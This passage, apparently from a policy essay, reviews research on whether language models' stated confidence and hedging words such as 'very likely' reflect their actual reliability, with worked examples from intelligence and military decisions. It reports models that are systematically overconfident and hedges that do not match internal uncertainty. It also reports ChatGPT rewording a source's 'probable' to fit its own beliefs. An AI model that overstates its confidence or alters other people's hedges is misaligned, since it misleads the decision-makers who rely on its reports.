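Anyone can measure agreement across repeated answers. The user asks the same question ten times, and the answers can differ because the model picks at random among the likely tokens. If seven replies name Shoup and three name his predecessor, Randolph Pate, the agreement is 70 percent. This method takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. It also fails when the model has thoroughly learned a mistake, because the model then gives the same wrong name all ten times.

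The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt from 2023 that asks for the model's best guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right. The model might reply "David Shoup" and "0.95". It produces this stated confidence the same way it produces the name, by writing tokens that are likely to come next. This process does not guarantee that "0.95" reflects the model's chance of being right.

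The same answer now has four scores: 47, 78, 70 and 95 percent. The score a political leader sees will nearly always be the last kind, because the model states it in its reply. It is also the only kind that is easy to apply to long advice. For example, token probabilities for a paragraph recommending a raid would mostly measure how predictable the wording is.

Early research tried all three methods, and none was clearly best. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models rate proposed answers, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, but Miao Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence.

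### Small changes in the question

Seemingly trivial details can change the results of such comparisons. Kim and Kang tested five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability twice, once after the question alone and once after the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

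The average token score of the same answers rose from 15 percent to 73 percent, and the score's discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The discrimination of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so stated confidence looked better than token probabilities in the first comparison and worse in the second. The method with the lower calibration error changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Government software will add its own instructions to a model, so a calibration test run with other instructions may not describe the system a minister uses.

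Kim and Kang also supplied the answers and had the models write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They gave both answers the same number in 46 percent of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher number in 22 percent. Spelling a correct answer in its standard form, which was also closer to how the models usually write it, raised confidence by 11 points. An aide who asks a model like these how likely an analyst's assessment is to be right would therefore get a weak check.

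These were small models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering subjects from mathematics to law. Larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, while the smallest gave numbers close to random guesses. But the gains leveled off with size, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how reliable its confidence was. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, which got 67 percent right, yet Qwen's confidence was among the most reliable and GPT-4.1's was poor.

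For some methods, calibration and discrimination were also nearly unrelated across the 80 models, so a leader needs developers to report both. Discrimination was over 10 percent better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Scores that a second model derived from the hedging words in a model's answer did roughly 10 percent better than stated numbers on both measures.

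### Why so many answers come with a 95 or a 100

Language models leave most of the 101 whole numbers on a percentage scale unused when they state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence on three tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different numbers.

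| Model | Most common number | Share of answers with it | Share with the top three numbers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 76% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 79% | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 72% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 68% | 0.17 |

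GPT-5.2 was right in 85 percent of the cases where it stated 95 percent confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 79 percent of the cases where it stated 100. An aide who knew these figures could correct Gemini's overstatement by reading its "100" as 79. But Gemini was right in 78 percent of all cases, so the leader would learn hardly anything about the case at hand from the corrected number.

Dai and Wang nonetheless report a discrimination of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Across the three tests combined, two-thirds of the answers have a stated confidence of 100 and the rest are only slightly less accurate, so discrimination could not exceed about 0.57. Calculating discrimination for each test and then averaging the results may explain some of the difference.

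The choice of scale affects the result. When Dai and Wang let the models choose only between 60 and 100, the answers stayed bunched near the top, which suggests that the models tend to choose particular numbers rather than particular positions on the scale. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model. Dai and Wang measured the share of the available information about right and wrong answers that the stated confidence preserved, where 1 means all of it. Changing the scale takes no extra effort and raised this share modestly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

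Numbers may also bring out more overconfidence than words do. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 300 short stories that left a question open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The right reply is that it might be. When the model answered in words, it was wrongly certain in 14 percent of the stories. When it could write "I don't know", the figure was 27 percent. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80 percent of them.

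This contrast probably overstates the difference. The numerical prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and the model had to write the number without giving an answer. A 5 could have meant that the pencil was certainly in the blue box, or that the story certainly did not give enough information to tell. The model also ran with its reasoning mode off, and a larger model or one that uses reasoning might do better.

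The same researchers looked inside the model for patterns of internal activity, called features, that pushed it toward uncertain wording. They found that certainty was roughly the default, and that the model produced a "might" only when a small group of features overrode it. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in words, but only 1 of 241 in numbers. In those numerical errors, the model had given the "5" an average probability of 0.95, so the answer was hard to change.

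*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers a more general explanation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Miao and Ungar fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. They then fitted another weighted sum to predict the confidence the model would state. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04.

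So the model's internal activity contained a fairly good estimate of its chance of being right, but the model made little use of that estimate when it stated its confidence as a number. Asking it to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one prompt made this mismatch worse. A related measure of similarity fell from 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence to −0.63 when it did both.

Miao and Ungar used this to correct the numbers, reading the internal estimate for each question and then adjusting the model's activity until the stated confidence matched it. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are large gains, but each confidence figure was an average of 50 generated ratings. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions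 with known answers, and they have not shown that it works for models larger than 8 billion parameters. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports the underlying idea. After calibration training, a model stated much lower confidence in its wrong answers without becoming less accurate, apparently because the training sharpened a signal the model already had.

Models may ignore that signal because their usual training doesn't reward using it. Developers commonly train reasoning models on mathematics and code with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A wrong answer stated with 99 percent confidence therefore gets the same reward as one stated with 55 percent, and nothing in the training lowers the number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident.

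Researchers agree less about the effect of the earlier stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Miao and Ungar cite studies in which this training made overconfidence worse, but Tao and colleagues found that the assistant versions of Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than the raw ones. Both findings can be true because this training may raise both accuracy and confidence, and whether calibration improves depends on which rises more.

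### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This makes them better at hard problems, so it might also make them better at detecting when they are unsure, but the evidence is mixed.

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and reasoning improved the confidence estimates at every size. In the models they examined closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20 percent. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models that reason step by step tend to be better calibrated. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as problems grew harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident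 even as they missed more solutions.

But longer reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from the UN's climate panel, with increasing amounts of reasoning. The model was overconfident by 6 points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with 384 tokens of reasoning. On data from the IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, its overconfidence rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. On these questions, going from little to much reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Anthropic's Claude.

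These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The climate study compared the model's confidence with the level that experts had assigned to each statement. The experts' level is close to what intelligence services call analytic confidence, and a model can overrate it without being wrong about the facts. The study of wrong answers included no right ones, so accuracy was zero and the calibration error equaled the model's average confidence. It shows that long reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, but not whether calibration gets worse overall, since confidence may rise just as much or more on questions the model gets right.

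The favorable results also need careful interpretation, because reasoning can lower calibration error just by raising accuracy. Suppose a model always states 95 percent, and reasoning raises its accuracy from 70 to 85 percent. Its calibration error falls from 0.25 to 0.10, although it has become no better at judging its own answers. Tao and colleagues also found modest gains in discrimination, which this effect cannot explain.

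*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how reasoning could make a model overconfident. It assumes that the model settles on an answer at the start and that each later step builds on that answer. As consistent supporting text accumulates, the model becomes more confident, but it is no more likely to be right, since the answer was already fixed.

The conclusion follows from the assumption, so the question is how often models revise their assessments while reasoning. A model that finds an error in its working can replace the answer or lower its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) shows that training can encourage this. It trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The trained model's confidence rose more between the two statements on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong.

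Reasoning should help most where it can uncover something new. A model can check a calculation by working through it again, but it cannot work out who led the Marine Corps if the name was missing from its training data. This fits with what *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found, that reasoning models and ordinary ones differed little on short factual questions. If a government lets users change how long a model reasons, it needs to test the model's calibration at each setting.

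### Figures for frontier models

The best-known test that records stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that nearly 1,000 experts helped to write. Models must give both an answer and a confidence level. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), last updated on August 7, 2025, calibration errors ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. The most accurate model got 25.3 percent of the questions right with a calibration error of 0.50, so its average stated confidence must have been very roughly 75 percent. This model was almost certainly GPT-5, for which the University of Sydney (2026) gives the same accuracy.

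Scale AI squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in the ordinary calibration error. Its choice of questions matters more, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a model states 95 percent confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, which is perfect calibration. On an exam built from the other 50, the same model will have a calibration error of 0.95. Scale AI's exam is therefore good evidence that models do not recognize unusually hard questions, but it tells us little about how overconfident they are on ordinary ones. The test is fairer for newer models that were not used to select the questions, but only if the questions that older models failed do not also mislead the newer ones.

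These errors also come from an earlier generation of models. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the best accuracy on the exam, 38.3 percent, and models have improved a great deal since.

More recent tests mostly measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer, which is a cruder form of confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67 and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its definition suggests, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent that it did not answer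 correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer instead of declining on only 4 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A low rate can also come from declining very often, and a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8 percent. A leader might prefer a system that answers more questions correctly but sometimes guesses, or one that answers fewer correctly but usually declines when it lacks the answer, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

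Progress over the year was fast on either view. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The test's makers have since made it harder by removing questions that most models could answer.

Developers' own figures can change within a day. In September 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for its Astra model. The hallucination rate, or how often a model makes things up, was 4.2 percent in the early copies and 2 percent in a later one from the same day. The figure for the previous model dropped from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance, and it later changed the rate again. An official who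 quoted the rate that day could have been off by a factor of two.

A single accuracy figure can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, in groups of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to get every prompt in a group right. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors involved reading images, which is also a large part of what military systems do.

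For such tasks, a stated confidence of 97 percent could be perfectly calibrated for one reply and still make the model seem more dependable than it is. Asking the question several times in slightly different ways would expose part of the problem, because the answers would start to disagree, but a leader who sees only one reply would miss this disagreement.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

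If models overstate their confidence because nothing penalizes them for it, developers can add a penalty. It has to be the right kind. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right, and the penalty is the plain distance between its stated probability $p$ and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The average penalty is

$$0.7\,(1-p) + 0.3\,p = 0.7 - 0.4\,p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1$. This penalty teaches the model to state 100 percent whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

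Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, and the average penalty becomes $0.21 + (p - 0.7)^2$. The penalty is now lowest at the honest number, $p = 0.7$. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

Classifiers that output a probability directly can use the Brier score as it is. A language model writes its confidence as text, so Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the score. Their training works in four steps:

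1. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence.
2. Before it picks a number, the program reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100.
3. The program checks the answer and sets $y$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. It calculates the average Brier score over all the numbers the model might have written, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it:

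$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives "95" a probability of 0.8 and "40" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.75. Reversing the two probabilities would lower the penalty to about 0.31, so the adjustment shifts probability from "95" toward "40". If the answer is right, the adjustment shifts probability from "40" toward "95".

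Training does not require a target confidence for each question. Right answers push the model's stated confidence up, and wrong answers push it down. If the model gets 70 out of 100 similar questions right, these adjustments balance when it states 70 percent. Earlier methods needed a target for each question, which researchers had to estimate, for example by sampling up to 100 answers to it.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The table gives calibration errors before and after training, and average discrimination across all five sets.

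| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the other four | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The improvement was much larger on the kind of question the models had trained on. Llama's error fell almost to zero there, but by less than half on the other question sets. Qwen's error on school mathematics barely changed (0.131 before, 0.130 after). By comparison, asking Llama the same question three times and averaging its stated confidence barely changed its average error.

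Discrimination improved less than calibration. The trained models' discrimination scores were only 0.67 to 0.69, so in many pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they still gave the wrong answer higher confidence. A leader could take the models' stated confidence more literally than before training, but could not rely on it to identify mistakes.

Proper scoring does not always remove the crowding on round numbers either. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* examined methods that let the model write a number and then reward or penalize it for that one choice. Even after explicit calibration training, the models used only a few values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. The paper's own method, CREDO, reads confidence directly from the model rather than from written text, so training can correct it more precisely. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared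 on mathematics and code. ConfTuner avoids part of the problem because its penalty covers every number the model might have written.

Most governments will buy access to a commercial model whose internals they cannot change. Li and colleagues tested a way around this by training Llama to judge the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama's confidence scores had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for the confidence GPT-4o stated in its own answers. A small model can thus correct much of a larger one's overstatement. However, Llama was only slightly better than GPT-4o at telling which of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, with discrimination rising from 0.59 to 0.63.

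## What a language model means by "likely"

A model that helps draft intelligence reports has to choose probability words, as analysts do. Suppose officials tell a model to follow ICD 203, and it writes, "The hostages are very likely in the compound." An aide asks it the same question 100 times. In 60 replies the hostages are in the compound, and in 40 they are somewhere else.

The model might attach a different percentage to "very likely" than people do, or it might attach the usual percentage and still write a phrase that doesn't fit its own uncertainty. Putting the official table in the model's instructions could fix the first problem without fixing the second.

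### The percentages models attach to the words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review, which pools 20 studies.

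On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They also agreed closely with people, and with each other, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was over "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The human average combines two different readings, since some people took "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to fifty. Sherman Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and these results support his rule.

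The models gave the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. Petridis and colleagues report the sums for pairs of opposites, which would be 100 if the two words divided the scale exactly. The last column is half the difference between the two sums.

| Pair | People | Models | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely + unlikely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |
| Probable + improbable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
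| Very likely + very unlikely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Certain + impossible | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

If the figures for both words in a pair rose equally, the models' figure for "unlikely" would be about 21 percent, compared with 16 for people. That is just inside the official American range of 20 to 45 percent, so the models may be slightly closer to the official scale than the typical reader is, but that reader would still underestimate the models' figure by about five points. The figures also rose for positive words, and there was only weak evidence that they rose less than those for negative words such as "unlikely", which the paper's abstract singles out.

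Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse.

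An error of 4.5 points is about as good as the official scale allows. Suppose someone uses the seven ICD 203 ranges perfectly and converts each word back to the middle of its range. A number that falls at random in a range of width $w$ is on average $w/4$ from the middle, and it falls in that range with probability $w/100$. If the two end ranges extend to 0 and 100, the average error is

$$\sum \frac{w^2}{400} = \frac{5^2+15^2+25^2+10^2+25^2+15^2+5^2}{400} \approx 4.6.$$

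The best models now give words like "likely" consistent meanings that are close to the ones people give them. But the evidence comes from testing words in isolation with one wording of the question, and the human interpretations used for comparison are more than 35 years old.

Older models differed more from people, at least on another test. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models' readings of 17 expressions in short narratives with those of 123 people surveyed. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even" but differed significantly on 12 expressions. Its median reading differed from theirs by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". GPT-4's median reading of "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, which is a risk for anyone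 who uses a model on foreign-language reports.

One of the researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that when a chatbot uses a word like "likely", "it's not assessing the odds the way we do". The underlying study tested models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the 2026 comparison is a better guide to how current models interpret these words.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A model that summarizes intelligence also has to pass on other people's hedges. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the *speaker* thought the statement was. Seven of the models gave answers similar to people's when the statement was one nobody could check, such as whether Maria's boss has two pets.

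The researchers then used statements that were plainly true or false. Sonia's "likely" should stand for the same probability whether or not she is right. But the models gave the same hedge a higher probability when the statement was true, and this effect was much larger in models than in people.

The effect also appeared in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each describing a finding that scientists called "probable". When the finding was that human activity drives climate change, ChatGPT wrote in its headline that scientists "conclude" it. When the finding was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

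This habit would be dangerous in an intelligence summary, even though an editor might prefer both headlines because the first claim is true and the second is false. Analysts are most useful when they report something surprising, and a model's training data may predate the events they report. If an analyst writes that a long-standing ally is "probably" preparing to change sides, a model with this bias could change "probably" to "possibly", and the leader would think the analyst had chosen the weaker word. These models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. The 2026 comparison doesn't show whether it has, because it tested the words on their own and not as part of statements.

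### Whether the word fits the model's own uncertainty

A model can define a phrase correctly and still misuse it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o answer science questions with hedges. For each phrase, they then calculated the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. The value for "very likely" was 0.36, though people read the phrase as 0.85. "I think" sounds weaker, but its value was 0.71, so it marked more reliable answers than "very likely" did.

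The order of the phrases is better evidence than their exact values, which run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain". That range suggests that the researchers stretched the values to fill the scale. In another test, on school mathematics, Duan and colleagues used people's readings of GPT-4o's hedges to predict which answers were right. The readings separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.41, although the same method beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

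Duan and colleagues compared hedges with the truth. Research on faithful expression instead compares them with the model's own uncertainty, usually with a measure that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's agreement across repeated answers. The confidence $C$ is the share of replies that do not contradict the answer under test.
2. Have another model rate how certain the answer sounds to a human reader, from 0 to 1. Researchers call this its decisiveness, $D$.
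3. Subtract the gap between the two from 1:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

In the hostage case, $C$ is 0.60. People typically read "very likely" as 85 percent, so $F$ is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. "Likely", which people read as 69 percent, would score 0.91. The unhedged statement "the hostages are in the compound" would score 0.60.

To score a model on a set of questions, researchers sort its answers into ten groups by $C$ and average the groups' scores. A model that always sounds certain has $D = 1$, so each group's score equals its value of $C$. Those values are spread evenly from near 0 to near 1, so they average 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore means the model's wording reveals nothing about its uncertainty.

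The number of times an aide repeats the question also matters. If a model gives an answer 80 percent of the time in the long run, about 12 percent of sets of ten responses will contain that answer six times or fewer. An aide who wants to challenge a "very likely" should therefore ask more than ten times.

### Hedges that change meaning with the subject

A model might use each phrase consistently in its own way, so that "very likely", for example, always means 60 percent agreement. An aide could then learn what each phrase means and translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, the study averaged the agreement behind the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the agreement behind new sentences with the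 same phrase.

The average error was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same set of questions, and 12 to 29 points when they came from a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, more than the width of any range in the ICD 203 table. An aide who worked out what GPT-5 meant by "likely" on one subject could not safely apply that meaning to another.

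The phrases Gemini 3.1 Pro used all stood for nearly the same level of agreement, so changing the subject had little effect on what they meant. This made the model look much steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but a reader could hardly use its phrases to tell one level of agreement from another.

Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a similar order from subject to subject, largely because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as another "phrase". When the unhedged sentences were left out, the correlation between the orders on different subjects fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With models like these, a leader can learn something from whether the model hedged, but much less from which hedge it used.

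### Reasoning models that sound unsure

Before they answer, reasoning models write text full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured confidence at individual steps of this text in three ways: from token probabilities alone, from those probabilities combined with the model's internal activity, and from agreement among ten new continuations of the reasoning from the same point.

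The two models studied most closely, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78, which means a typical gap of roughly 22 to 34 points between how confident the text sounded and the model's actual confidence. Telling the models to report their confidence faithfully raised their accuracy but left these scores almost unchanged.

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. The table shows results on graduate-level science questions, using a confidence measure based partly on the models' internal activity.

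| Model | How certain it sounded | Measured confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

After the training, both models sounded far less sure, though their measured confidence rose slightly. A leader who finds the reasoning reassuringly cautious may be responding only to its writing style. The original Qwen model's high score isn't impressive either, because the model sounded certain nearly all the time and its measured confidence was nearly always high.

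The three measures of confidence often gave different results for the same text. The correlation between how certain a whole chain of reasoning sounded and its measured confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured with token probabilities, but only 0.10 with repeated continuations. "The model's own uncertainty" may therefore not be a single quantity that words could express, and a developer who claims that a model expresses its uncertainty faithfully should say which measure was used. A busy minister would read the final answers, and the study leaves open how faithful those are.

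### Training a model to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose hedges that match how often their own answers agree. They took ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how far the answers agreed. They then looked up a phrase for that level of agreement in a table, had a second model work the phrase into each answer, and trained the original model on the results, all without needing to know the correct answers.

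Their table is close to the official American one. It uses "likely" for agreement of 55 to 70 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 90 percent, so it would have changed the answer about the hostages to "likely". The faithfulness scores below are for new questions from the same collection.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
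| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Before training, the models' wording revealed almost nothing about their uncertainty, and asking them to hedge helped only a little. Training helped much more, and the trained 13B model did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The method also worked with a different set of phrases, which suggests that an agency could train a model on the ICD 203 terms.

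However, the trained models' answers can be very odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge fits the model's agreement rate, but the sentence addresses whether Elsley directed it, not who did. More than half of the 13B model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", because it was mostly guessing and its replies rarely agreed. A leader who read that it was "almost impossible" that the hostages were in the warehouse would conclude that they were somewhere else, when the phrase indicated only that the model was guessing. Intelligence services avoid this confusion by stating analytic confidence separately from likelihood, but a single scale of hedges combines the two.

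Training of this kind also does not correct a model's errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, faithful wording will present that answer as certain. The tests covered only short factual answers from small open models, while military advice contains many connected claims. For models that a government cannot retrain, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the hedges in a finished answer, and reports better results than prompting alone.

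### "Very likely" under the American rules

The sentence "the hostages are very likely in the compound" passes the easiest checks under ICD 203, because "very likely" is in ODNI's table of likelihood terms and the sentence doesn't also state a confidence level.

If the 60 percent agreement is the model's real estimate, "very likely" is the wrong term, because it stands for 80 to 95 percent, and 60 percent is "likely". Under ODNI's standard on accuracy, the reader should also receive the message the analyst intended. The mistake could change a decision. If a raid would succeed nine times in ten when the hostages are there, a leader who takes "very likely" as 85 percent will put its chance of success at about 77 percent. With the model's estimate of 60 percent, the chance is 54 percent. A leader who requires 75 percent would approve the raid based on the words "very likely" but refuse it based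 on the model's estimate.

The leader needs to know about the 40 dissenting replies even if they are random error. The model's developer could object that agreement among replies is not an estimate of likelihood, and the evidence may indeed support 85 percent. The sentence would then use the right word but still fall short of the rules, because ODNI also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty. An estimate that changes when someone repeats the question has an unstable basis, and British analysts would have to reflect that in their rating of analytic confidence.

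The developer could settle part of the argument with a record showing that the model's "very likely" statements come true 85 percent of the time. The phrase would then be well calibrated even though it did not match the agreement rate, and calibration should matter more to a leader. But few such records can exist for hostage rescues, whereas an aide can measure agreement on any question before the decision.

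No published study appears to have tested models directly against ODNI's standard on uncertainty. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an intelligence office in the US Air Force's 55th Wing asks how anyone could verify that models comply with ICD 203. The question mentions objectivity, political independence and traceable sources, but not uncertainty. A 2024 report from Harvard's Belfer Center on whether AI can meet the analytic standards has sections on two other standards, separating evidence from assumptions and analyzing alternatives. The closest result comes from the University of Virginia, where NSPDI's *Testing Time* assessed 13 models on data that change over time, which are common in intelligence work, and found that the models struggle to express uncertainty.

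A basic test would be inexpensive. A program can check whether each term is in the official table and whether a confidence level appears in the same sentence. Asking the model the same question repeatedly can show whether the agreement rate falls within the term's range. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to score one model on roughly 1,000 questions, with 20 answers to each. Checking whether the model gave the true reasons for its uncertainty would be much harder and would probably still need an experienced analyst.

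## Whether tested calibration carries over to military advice

Suppose a developer shows a president that a model's 80 percent estimates came true 80 percent of the time on ten thousand test questions. The model now gives a hostage raid an 80 percent chance of success. There is a serious argument against trusting the figure for the raid because of the test:

1. Developers measure calibration on many similar questions with known answers.
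2. Decisions to use force are few and unlike one another.
3. A government sees the result only of the option it chooses.
4. An opponent may plant evidence to mislead the adviser.
5. So a good test score gives a leader weak grounds for trusting the model's numbers in a crisis.

If the argument is right, the leader cannot tell from the test whether the model is wrong about the raid. Each premise has a reply, but some replies are much better than others.

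### From exam questions to open ones

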